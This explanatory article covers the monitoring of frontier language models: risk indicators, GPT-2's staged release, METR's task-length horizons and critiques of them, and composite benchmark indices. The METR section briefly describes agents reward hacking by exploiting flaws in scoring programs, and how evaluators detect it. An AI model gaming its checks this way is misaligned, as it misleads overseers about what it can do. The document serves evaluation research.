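# Monitoring Frontier Language Models: Capability and Deployment Indicators, Signs of Societal Risk, and Release Decisions

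## What is monitored, and how it began with GPT-2

Monitoring frontier language models means repeatedly measuring what the most capable AI systems can do, how they behave, how people use them and what harm results, so that developers and governments can see a rising risk in time to act. A language model is a program that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. Developers train it on a very large body of text, adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of ability yet reached, so a model may lose that status within a year as newer ones surpass it.

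In February 2019 the frontier included GPT-2, a model from the American company OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained only to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening passage, it could continue in a matching style for a page or more. This text had no effect until a person used it. It usually took a few tries to get a good sample. On familiar topics such as Brexit, about half the attempts were reasonable. Some passages contained mistakes such as fires burning under water.

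Many of today's systems are agents. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as an AI system that uses tools and acts on its surroundings with little or no human oversight, for example by creating files, taking actions on the web or delegating work to other agents. Agents change what there is to monitor because their output can itself be an action, such as deleting a file or sending a payment, whereas the main worry with a text generator is what a person will do with the text. People also have less chance to step in before an agent's mistake does damage.

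### Abilities, tendencies and indicators

A capability is something a model can do when someone tries hard to draw it out. This effort is called elicitation and includes prompts, tools and extra training. A failed test is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability unless the testers made a serious attempt to elicit it, because a better prompt might have worked.

A behavioural tendency is what a model tends to do in a given setting. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "propensity" and gives the example of a system that assigns staff to tasks. The system may be fully able to find the most productive allocation but still assign work unfairly because it favours one gender or age group. Testing only its ability to find that allocation would not reveal the bias.

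The two also call for different mathematics. In the standard model of ability, which comes from the theory of exam design, the chance of success on a task is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the ability of the test-taker, b the difficulty of the task and a the steepness of the curve. At θ = b the chance is 50%, and more ability always helps. With a tendency, too much can be as bad as too little. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore multiply two such curves, one rising at a lower limit and one falling at an upper limit, and rescale the product so that it peaks at 1 midway between them. They illustrate it with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best. A reckless system goes for the $500 and an over-cautious one takes the $10. In tests on six families of models, Romero-Alvarado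 and colleagues predicted performance better from abilities and tendencies together than from either alone.

An indicator is a quantity measured repeatedly because changes in it are evidence about risk. The Energy Institute's *Performance indicators* (2011), a briefing note on industrial safety, distinguishes leading indicators, which are signs of how adequate an organisation's controls are before a problem occurs, from lagging indicators, which are evidence of how the controls performed once one has occurred. For language models, a test of hacking skill before release is a leading indicator, and a count of reported break-ins is a lagging one.

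An indicator's usefulness depends on how early it gives warning and, separately, on whether it tracks the right hazard. Hopkins (2009) discusses the Baker panel, which examined safety at the oil company BP and criticised its reliance on after-the-fact measures. The panel also warned companies against using indicators of personal safety to measure process safety, the control of hazards in the plant itself. A refinery can have few workplace injuries and still be close to an explosion. Similarly, a low count of rude chatbot replies is no evidence about the risk of a cyberattack.

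In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) also distinguish measurement from monitoring. Measurement is gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and monitoring is doing so continually, so that meaningful changes show up. One of their examples is Gender Shades, a one-off audit in 2018 that found commercial face-analysis systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types. Companies keep updating such systems, and a product that passes one year may fail the next, so a regulator needs repeated audits. Whittlestone and Clark, who wanted governments to build this capacity themselves, add that results from monitoring different things can be compared. For example, if offensive uses of AI in computer security were growing much faster than defensive ones, a government would have to track both to notice the imbalance.

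### From a measurement to a decision

Monitoring is a cycle. Someone measures a model, compares the result with a threshold, decides whether to release, restrict or withhold the model, and then observes what happens, which produces new measurements. A threshold is a level of an indicator, or a described ability, at which a specified action is required. An alert threshold is set lower, to give warning while there is still time to prepare.

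Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", because language models' abilities change faster than evidence about their effects on society arrives. A government that acts early may lock in a useless or harmful rule, while one that takes the simpler course of waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to harm. Leading indicators ease this dilemma but do not remove it, because someone still has to judge how well they predict harm.

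That judgement is difficult because ability is only one ingredient of risk. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, treats capabilities as sources of risk that lead to harm only through people, targets and circumstances. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) describes the path in stages: a developer builds a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it, and an initial harm leads to wider damage. For example, a model that can write convincing fraudulent emails leads to fraud only if criminals can get access to it and intend to use it. Even then, staff training and a second login check may stop the emails from working, and good backups may limit the loss if they do work. Risk therefore depends on ability, access, intent and society's defences, and a change in any of them can raise it while the model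 stays the same. In accidents, nobody has to intend harm, and the model's own behavioural tendencies matter more.

In practice, developers monitor a narrower range of indicators. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that they commonly use capability as a stand-in for risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed the safety policies of twelve developers and found that ten scored 10% or lower on monitoring outside factors, such as the skill of attackers or the falling cost of drawing out a model's abilities. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes indicators of how vulnerable a society is and how well it can cope and adapt, including its reliance on digital services and the number and severity of the cyberattacks it suffers.

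### The staged release of GPT-2

The release of GPT-2 was an early, small-scale example of this whole process, years before developers based release decisions on large sets of tests. In its February 2019 announcement, OpenAI listed the misuses it feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and automated spam and phishing. It withheld the full model and published a much smaller version. In May, as MIT Technology Review later reported, OpenAI began describing this as a "staged release", in which it would publish larger versions one at a time and study the effects in between. It published the last version in November, about nine months after the first.

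| Released (2019) | Parameters | Share of full size | Credibility score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | not given |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | 6.91 |

(OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

The announcement included many standard test scores. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a system can work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, GPT-2 scored 70.7%, compared with a previous record of 63.7% and a human level above 92%. But when OpenAI explained its decision on the 355-million-parameter version in May, it did not list test scores among the factors it had considered. Those factors were how easily various users could get coherent text from each model size, how much human help the process needed, how soon others might build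 the same thing, evidence of actual use, proofs of concept, demand for beneficial uses, and advice from experts and other stakeholders. OpenAI attached no number to any of them and had set no threshold in advance.

The main capability indicator was how believable people found the text. Researchers at Cornell University showed people news-style articles generated by GPT-2. Readers rated selected outputs of the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66% of the time, and those of the larger models about 75% of the time, close to the result for real news articles. OpenAI explained that, for the Cornell results it cited in August, a person had generated samples and periodically picked some to show to readers, to imitate how a disinformation team would work. This is a reasonable way to measure the capability, since a propagandist would also discard passages with obvious errors, but it overstates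 the quality of the model's unaided output. The gap between synthetic and real articles also varied. In one cohort, 72% of readers judged the synthetic articles credible, against 83% for articles from the New York Times.

OpenAI drew opposite lessons from these studies. In August it wrote that such findings made it more cautious about releasing models. In November, with the scores in the table, it was "more inclined" to release the full model because the gain over the previous version was so small. Roughly doubling the model from 355 to 774 million parameters had added 0.65 points, and the next doubling added 0.19. Both readings are defensible, since the August one concerns the level of risk and the November one concerns what Bengio and colleagues call marginal risk, the amount that a release adds to the risk from existing models and technologies. The weakness of the marginal argument here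 is that the 774-million-parameter model was available because OpenAI had released it in August. Compared with the 355-million-parameter version released in May, the full model's gain was 0.84 points. If a developer compares each model only with its own last release, small increases can add up to a large one.

A second set of measurements concerned defence, specifically whether GPT-2's text could be distinguished from human writing. A simple detector's accuracy fell from 88% on the smallest model's output to 74% on the largest model's. For the November release, OpenAI built a stronger detector by training an existing language model, RoBERTa, to distinguish GPT-2's output from web pages. It identified about 95% of the text from the full-size model.

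An accuracy of 95% is too low for a filter working alone. Suppose a website receives a million posts, 10,000 of them machine-written, and the detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds. It flags 9,500 of the machine-written posts and 49,500 human ones, so about five in six accusations are false. At 99.9% accuracy it would flag 9,990 machine-written posts and 990 human ones. OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy, and had found that fine-tuning a model (training it further on chosen material) made its output harder to detect. The estimate was the closest thing to a numerical threshold in the GPT-2 release, but it described a useful detector, and the company never made it a condition of release. In November OpenAI released the model even though the detector fell short, and advised combining detection with human judgement, data about where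 a text came from, and public education.

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies also used fine-tuning to test directly whether GPT-2 could be misused. They trained versions of the model on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, and OpenAI reported that the resulting models could generate propaganda for each ideology. This showed that misuse was possible, while the deployment indicator covered whether anyone was actually doing it.

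OpenAI watched online forums for signs that people were misusing GPT-2, with three tiers of actor in mind. The lowest tier was people with little skill or money, some ideologically motivated and some merely curious. The middle tier was people with moderate programming skill who might build a malicious product, such as a spam tool. The top tier was well-funded expert groups, including state-backed ones. By November, OpenAI had seen some talk of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases, and it concluded that there was no strong evidence of misuse so far.

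The staged design made good use of this lagging indicator, since misuse of one version would have been an early warning about the next. But curious amateurs discuss their plans in public and state-backed groups generally do not, so the lack of such discussion on the forums was most informative about amateurs, the least dangerous tier. For the other tiers, OpenAI depended on what it had called "expert-informed inferences about unobservable uses". The stages were also only about three months apart, and a patient group could have needed longer than that to build something on the smaller models.

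Withholding the larger versions of GPT-2 was useful only while nobody else could make them. OpenAI acknowledged from the start that some researchers could reproduce its results, and said it hoped to limit their number at first and give the field time for discussion. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company NVIDIA had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters, over five times the size of the one OpenAI was holding back. Nobody had yet published a model of GPT-2's full size, and two other teams had also adopted staged releases, one at the software company Hugging Face and one shared by the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. By November, other groups had released larger language models, so there was little reason to delay further. OpenAI kept to its schedule mainly so that later developers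 would have one complete staged release to study.

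## Task length as a measure of general ability

OpenAI published GPT-2's test scores as percentages on separate exams. Such scores are hard to translate into anything a person would pay for or worry about, and once models approach 100%, the test is saturated, meaning it no longer distinguishes between them. In March 2025, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, California, proposed human working time as a different unit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

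The resulting chart became one of the best known in the field. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) that the New York Times compared it to Moore's law, the long-running exponential growth in the number of transistors on a computer chip. They add that the chart helped start a campaign to slow AI development, whose supporters include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders.

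### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A typical task is to write a certain function or train a classifier. Each task is self-contained, and a program scores the result.

To give each task a length, METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt it as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A task typically gets about four attempts. METR excludes the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the nth root of the product of n values. If three people need 1, 2 and 4 hours, the task counts as 2 hours long, compared with an ordinary average of 2 hours 20 minutes. For 29% of the tasks in the current set, METR had no valid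 timings and used an expert's figure instead.

Next, in the elicitation step, METR connects the model to a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and returns the results of its actions, and adjusts the set-up on a small group of practice tasks. METR then runs the resulting agent six times on each task in the main set, with limits on time and on the amount of text the agent may process.

Some successes are false because the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. METR looks for it with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious runs and correct the scores. Without this step, a model that cheats more often would appear more capable. The whole evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks per model.

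The last step is to fit a curve to the successes and failures:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the length of a task in human time, p(t) is the predicted chance of success, h is the time horizon (the task length at which the fitted curve crosses 50%), and b is the steepness of the curve. This is the same ability curve as in exam theory, with log₂ h as the ability and log₂ t as the difficulty. The values of h and b are those that best match the results, with less weight given to each task in a large family of similar ones.

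Suppose h is 4 hours and b is 0.69. A 1-hour task is two halvings shorter than 4 hours, so the exponent is −0.69 × 2 = −1.38. Since e^(−1.38) is about 0.25, the chance of success is 1/1.25, or 80%. A 16-hour task is two doublings longer than 4 hours, so the exponent is 1.38. Since e^(1.38) is about 4, the chance of success is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. With this value of b, every doubling of task length halves the odds of success.

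| Task length | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 2 hours | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 16 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

This agent's 80% horizon is therefore 1 hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon.

A 4-hour horizon is a measure of task difficulty, though people often take it to mean that an agent can work alone for 4 hours. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success on an individual task near its horizon can also be well above or below 50%. In METR's example, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes at the time. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

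That pattern limits how much retrying helps. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, three attempts would solve 87.5% of tasks (1 − 0.5³), but on GPT-5's pattern the share solved would level off at around two-thirds. Nguyen and Fithian found the same clustering across all models. Results were unanimous in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, compared with the about 60% that the standard fit would imply if runs were independent.

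### The trend up to May 2026

The March 2025 paper's main finding was that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every 7 months since 2019, a little more than a threefold increase per year. METR revised the measurements in January 2026 in *Time Horizon 1.1*. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, many of them because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or the task was easy to cheat on. The set grew from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take people 8 hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then remeasured 14 of its 33 models.

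| Model | Horizon on original tasks, minutes (95% interval) | Horizon on revised tasks, minutes (95% interval) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

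Estimates for the older models fell and those for the newer ones rose, which made the trend line steeper. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for those released since 2024, although no model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably just have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and says it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

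The original and revised task sets share 155 tasks (*Within-task hazards of AI agents*, 2026), so the revision does not independently confirm the first result. METR itself warns that the overlap makes agreement between the two sets less informative than it looks.

By February 2026 even the larger task set was becoming too easy for the models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by the METR researcher Cotra (2026), reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because estimating the task length at which success drops to 50% requires tasks that the model usually fails, and few were left. Of the 19 software tasks that Cotra counted as longer than 8 hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it noted there that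 measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that task set.

### The November 2026 update

METR responded with a new set of tasks, some far longer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on the new tasks with checkable answers. The horizon on these tasks doubled about every 3.6 months, a rate of roughly tenfold a year.

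A rough check gives a slower rate, 4.2 months per doubling. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about 1 hour, reached by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Growing from 1 hour to 27 hours takes about 4.75 doublings (log₂ 27), spread here over 20 months.

The two doubling times can both be right. The rough check uses only two points, whereas a fitted trend uses every model in between and depends on the starting date. More importantly, the rough check compares a 1-hour figure from the old tasks with a 27-hour figure from the new ones. A doubling time of 3.6 months implies 5.6 doublings in 20 months, or 47-fold growth. The rough check would also give 3.6 months if the estimate for the March 2025 model fell from 60 minutes to 34 on the new tasks. A 43% drop is quite possible, since the January revision lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%.

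For the same reason, the new figure is weak evidence that progress has sped up during 2026. It equals about 110 days, which is shorter than the 131 days that METR found in January for models released since 2023 but longer than the 89 days for models released since 2024.

In January 2026, Cotra's median guess for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. After seeing the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra called that guess much too conservative and expected more than 100 hours. In November, METR reported 27 hours, which is close to the original guess, although the new tasks may be harder for their length than the ones Cotra had in mind.

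METR also added tasks that call for judgment, where no program can check the answer. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's staff to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, an improvement on a year earlier, when every model was clearly below it. METR has too few tasks of this kind to estimate a doubling time for the improvement.

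### Testing the statistics

METR's curve rests on the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on 228 tasks and 26 models by replacing log₂ t in the formula with a flexible curve f(log₂ t), which could bend to fit the data but never slope downwards. To check whether this improved predictions, they divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted the curve on four and predicted the results on the fifth. The flexible curve was more accurate than the straight line on all twelve of their measures.

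The fitted curve was close to straight except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. A task that takes a person 25 minutes is hardly more difficult for an AI than one that takes 3, so a small gain in ability can move a model's horizon from one end of that range to the other. As an invented example, suppose that each doubling of length normally adds 1 unit of difficulty, but only 0.2 units in the flat stretch. Going from 2 to 30 minutes is 3.9 doublings, so it would need an improvement of 0.8 units, less than a single doubling needs elsewhere. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

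The correction changes the overall trend only slightly. It mostly affects models from the GPT-4 period, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for the strongest models the old and new curves nearly coincide. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted their estimates of each model's underlying ability, without converting them to minutes, the result was almost identical to METR's chart. The chart therefore seems to be a good record of growing ability, but with labels in minutes that are partly wrong. Nguyen and Fithian are mainly concerned about the future, because longer tasks could contain further flat or steep stretches that a straight-line fit would not reveal.

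Errors in the human times are a separate problem, because METR's calculation treats each time as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the horizons. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between one person and another would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 4-hour horizon could be 1.7 hours or 9.2 hours.

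If every human time is too long by the same factor, so is every horizon, but the doubling time does not change because it depends only on the ratios between horizons. A 2.3-fold error equals 1.2 doublings, so at the November rate it shifts the date when a model reaches a given horizon by only about four months.

The direction of some errors is known. METR ignores failed human attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, and ErnestScribbler found that counting those attempts raises horizons by 28–47%. But METR believes its times are too long for experts who already know the project, because its contractors start with no background. An error could change the trend if it grows with task length. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, the long tasks would look too short, and true growth would be faster than measured growth. ErnestScribbler could not test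 this without more data and has asked METR for it.

The 80% horizons deserve less trust than the 50% ones. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss argues that the 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because tasks of equal length vary widely in difficulty and the difficult ones lower the horizon more than the easy ones raise it. Moss calculates that correcting for this would shift forecasts by no more than about a year.

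METR accepts part of the criticism. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) explained that its curve has only two parameters, so its predictions for short and long tasks cannot change independently, and that the 80% horizon had been "kind of an afterthought". Suppose the agent in the earlier example gets better at very long tasks, and the best fit becomes h = 5 hours and b = 0.5. Its predicted success on 16-hour tasks rises from 20% to 30%, but its 80% horizon falls from 60 minutes to 44, even if it is no worse at any short task. METR said that a more flexible curve would be better, partly for this reason, but that it had wanted a method that was easy to understand.

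Simple mistakes can also distort the estimates. In March 2026 METR fixed an error in its use of regularisation, a technique that discourages extreme fitted values. The correction lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20% (METR, 2026, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*).

### Objections to the tasks

Better statistics cannot make up for the wrong tasks. In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objects that METR's tasks are unlike real work. Most jobs involve other people, unstated requirements and results that no program can score.

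METR largely agrees. It describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real work and compares its 2-hour tasks to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in 2 hours, not someone who already knows the project. Its original paper found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and in later work their results dropped substantially when METR judged the output as a whole instead of running automatic tests. But METR also reports similar exponential trends in other fields, although the horizons differ greatly between fields. METR therefore thinks a realistic set of tasks would give shorter horizons that still grow exponentially.

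Company data supports the first half of this view but casts doubt on the second. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used figures published by OpenAI and Google on their models' performance on tasks from their own staff. The 80% success horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates for the same models on METR's scale were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam also reports that the gap had grown since June, which would mean that ability at real work is increasing more slowly than METR's trend.

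Two features of the comparison probably exaggerate the gap. Naam converted a composite score into time horizons for these models instead of using METR's measurements, and the conversion adds error. And if Moss is right that METR's 80% horizons are ten times too long, this would explain most of a 33-fold difference, leaving a factor of three or four for the messiness of real work. But a gap does exist. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models actual work tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

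Human time may also be a poor guide to difficulty outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own attempt to apply the method to understanding videos, where the time people needed was only weakly related to whether an AI succeeded. Without that relationship, a horizon has little meaning, however carefully it is computed. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied the method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. The method ranked the models sensibly, and a different type of curve gave similar rankings, but the study treats the horizons as summaries of one benchmark rather than fixed properties of a model.

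Another objection is that few long tasks have measured times. Of the 31 tasks in the January 2026 set that take 8 hours or more, METR had timed people on only 5 and estimated the rest. It acknowledged this at the time, called its intervals "still very wide" and said it was building more long tasks. The November set contains longer tasks, but most of its human times are also estimates. The main obstacle is labour, because timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would need 3,200 hours of skilled work, more than a year and a half for one full-time employee.

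The length of a very long task is also hard to define. METR does not count a thousand 1-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could solve them in parallel. Cotra points out that most long projects can also be done partly in parallel. Several people can't usefully share the work of fixing one bug, but they can split a month-long project fairly well, and a project of several years has to be split. Agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore be able to make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well enough could itself take two months. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed instead measuring how long a large team would take.

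The remaining objection is that companies train their models to do well on the tests. In a comment on Transformer's website, Witkin writes that the leading developers are "aggressively fine-tuning" for METR's tasks and for similar tests in other fields. If so, the agreement between fields that METR cites would be less reassuring, because the same bias would affect all of them. Similarly, the three measures on which Epoch AI detected faster progress are concentrated in programming and mathematics, which developers have deliberately targeted and where a computer can check the answers used in training.

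To protect its results, METR keeps some tasks private, uses only model providers that agree not to store them, and looks for cheating. These measures make it harder for a model to memorise the answers, but they do not prevent a company from training on thousands of similar tasks. Whether such training counts as distortion is debatable, because the model may really have become better at software work with checkable results, which is what METR's tasks measure. It would be a mistake to assume that the model has improved equally at everything else, and the poor results on METR's judgment tasks are the clearest evidence against that assumption.

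### What a horizon implies about societal risk

Time horizons are most relevant to harms that would require an AI to complete a long series of dependent steps with little help, such as breaking into a company's network or automating AI research. A rising horizon is a leading indicator of these harms, and METR prioritizes models whose horizons will help someone assess them. Researchers have also estimated separate horizons for cyber tasks. But research also depends on judgment, so METR needed a different kind of study, carried out inside Anthropic, to estimate how much AI speeds up research there.

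How dangerous a given horizon is depends on how much failure the user can tolerate. An accounts department cannot use an agent that gets half its payments wrong. In the example with h = 4 hours and b = 0.69, extending the curve to 99% success gives a task length of only about two and a half minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could spoil the result. An attacker can often tolerate more failure, because they can see at once whether an attempt has worked and try another target if it has not. The 50% horizon may therefore overstate an agent's usefulness to a careful business but be a fair guide to its usefulness to a criminal.

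The doubling time also determines how much warning an alert threshold can give. If a government considers some horizon dangerous and sets its alert at half that level, it gets one doubling time to prepare, which is 7 months on the original trend but 3.6 months on the November one. An error of 2.3 times in the horizon is larger than this twofold margin, so when the alert went off, a model could already have passed the dangerous level in real working time. The warning is shorter still because METR publishes a horizon only once a model is public and does not measure every model. In May 2026, its list of recent models without a horizon included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

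Some harms don't require long tasks. The misuses OpenAI feared from GPT-2, such as spam and phishing, consist of tasks that take a person minutes or perhaps an hour. They are dangerous because of the number of copies and the people they reach, which a time horizon does not measure.

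## Composite scores, prediction error and compute

METR had to write longer tasks because models were failing too few of the old ones, and other tests become less useful for the same reason. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, traces the history of MMLU, a 2020 exam covering subjects from astronomy to international law. Random guessing earns 25%, GPT-2 scored 32.4% and GPT-3 scored 43.9%. GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a legitimate score can hardly exceed 93%, and a gap of a point or two between recent models may be due to chance. AI companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores.

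ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, frontier models scored under 1%. In November, the foundation verified a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up. The 100% score is the better estimate of Astra's capability, but the standard set-up is fairer for comparing models because it is the same for all of them. The test can no longer measure improvement on the adapted set-up.

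How long a test stays useful depends on how much its questions vary in difficulty. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a test whose questions are all about equally hard separates models well only near that level of ability. Mixing easy and hard questions covers a wider range, but leaves fewer questions at each level, which makes the results noisier.

Replacing a saturated test interrupts the record of progress. Humanity's Last Exam is a harder successor to MMLU, co-written by MMLU's lead author. When the exam appeared in early 2025, the best model scored 13.4%, and the leader in April 2026 scored 44.7%. These scores cannot be compared with MMLU's 90.2% because, as Lee points out, it is difficult to say how much harder the new exam is.

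### Joining benchmarks on one scale

Epoch AI addresses this problem with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one number per model. Epoch AI has listed 41 benchmarks in it. The formula, given in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, is the ability curve from exam theory again, with a whole benchmark in place of a single question:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

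C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as ability passes the difficulty level. As before, a model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%.

Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, D = 145.4. ARC-AGI, an earlier test in the same series as ARC-AGI-3, has a slope of 0.21. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08. A model with an ability of 150 is 4.6 points above the difficulty of both, so its exponent on ARC-AGI is −0.21 × 4.6, or about −0.97. Since e^(−0.97) is about 0.38, the expected score is 1/1.38, or 72%. The same calculation gives 59% on WeirdML.

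| Ability (C) | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

The calculation also works in reverse, from score to ability. If one model has been tested only on ARC-AGI and scored 72%, and another only on WeirdML and scored 39%, the curves put their abilities at about 150 and 140, so the two can be compared without a shared benchmark. This requires knowing each benchmark's difficulty and slope, which Epoch AI estimates at the same time as the models' abilities. It can do this because many models have been tested on several of the same benchmarks, and those overlapping results put the benchmarks and models on a common scale.

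Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, because scores near either end give little information about the model's ability. The current Bayesian method produces a range of plausible values for each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty, and Epoch AI publishes the average with a 90% interval. By convention, Epoch AI sets the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, for example, gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4.

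A single score hides differences between skills. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models, so no single ranking of difficulty suits both, and it fits four separate abilities instead. This weakness matters for monitoring risk because a model that became much better at hacking and slightly worse at everything else could keep the same index score.

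### What a gap on the scale means

People use the index to judge which model is ahead and how large an advance is. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that it can support only the first use. A one-degree rise on a thermometer is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, but AI capability has no such unit. Lewis holds that a one-point rise on the index may represent a small gain in one place and a huge one in another.

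In the ECI, the distance between two models' scores depends on the choice of curve. With a slope of 1, a model that scores 50% on a benchmark is level with its difficulty, one that scores 27% is 1 unit below, and one that scores 88% is 2 units above, so the last two are 3 units apart. The ECI uses the logistic curve, which is conventional, but Lewis notes that other curves can fit benchmark results just as well while spacing the models differently.

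Lewis considers that a fairly minor problem, because the broad picture stays the same when a different curve is used. The larger problem is that people design benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time. Benchmarks released since 2024 are on average about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, and they concentrate on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the skills that newer models were built for. Some of the faster growth that Epoch AI found in the index from April 2024 could therefore come from changes in the tests. Lewis calls the evidence for this far from conclusive.

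The objection applies to time horizons too. METR's estimate more than doubled between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. If hours measured ability directly, that one upgrade would be a bigger advance than all earlier AI progress combined, which Lewis finds absurd. Lewis considers the straight line on the ECI chart and the steep curve on METR's chart to be essentially the same picture with different vertical axes.

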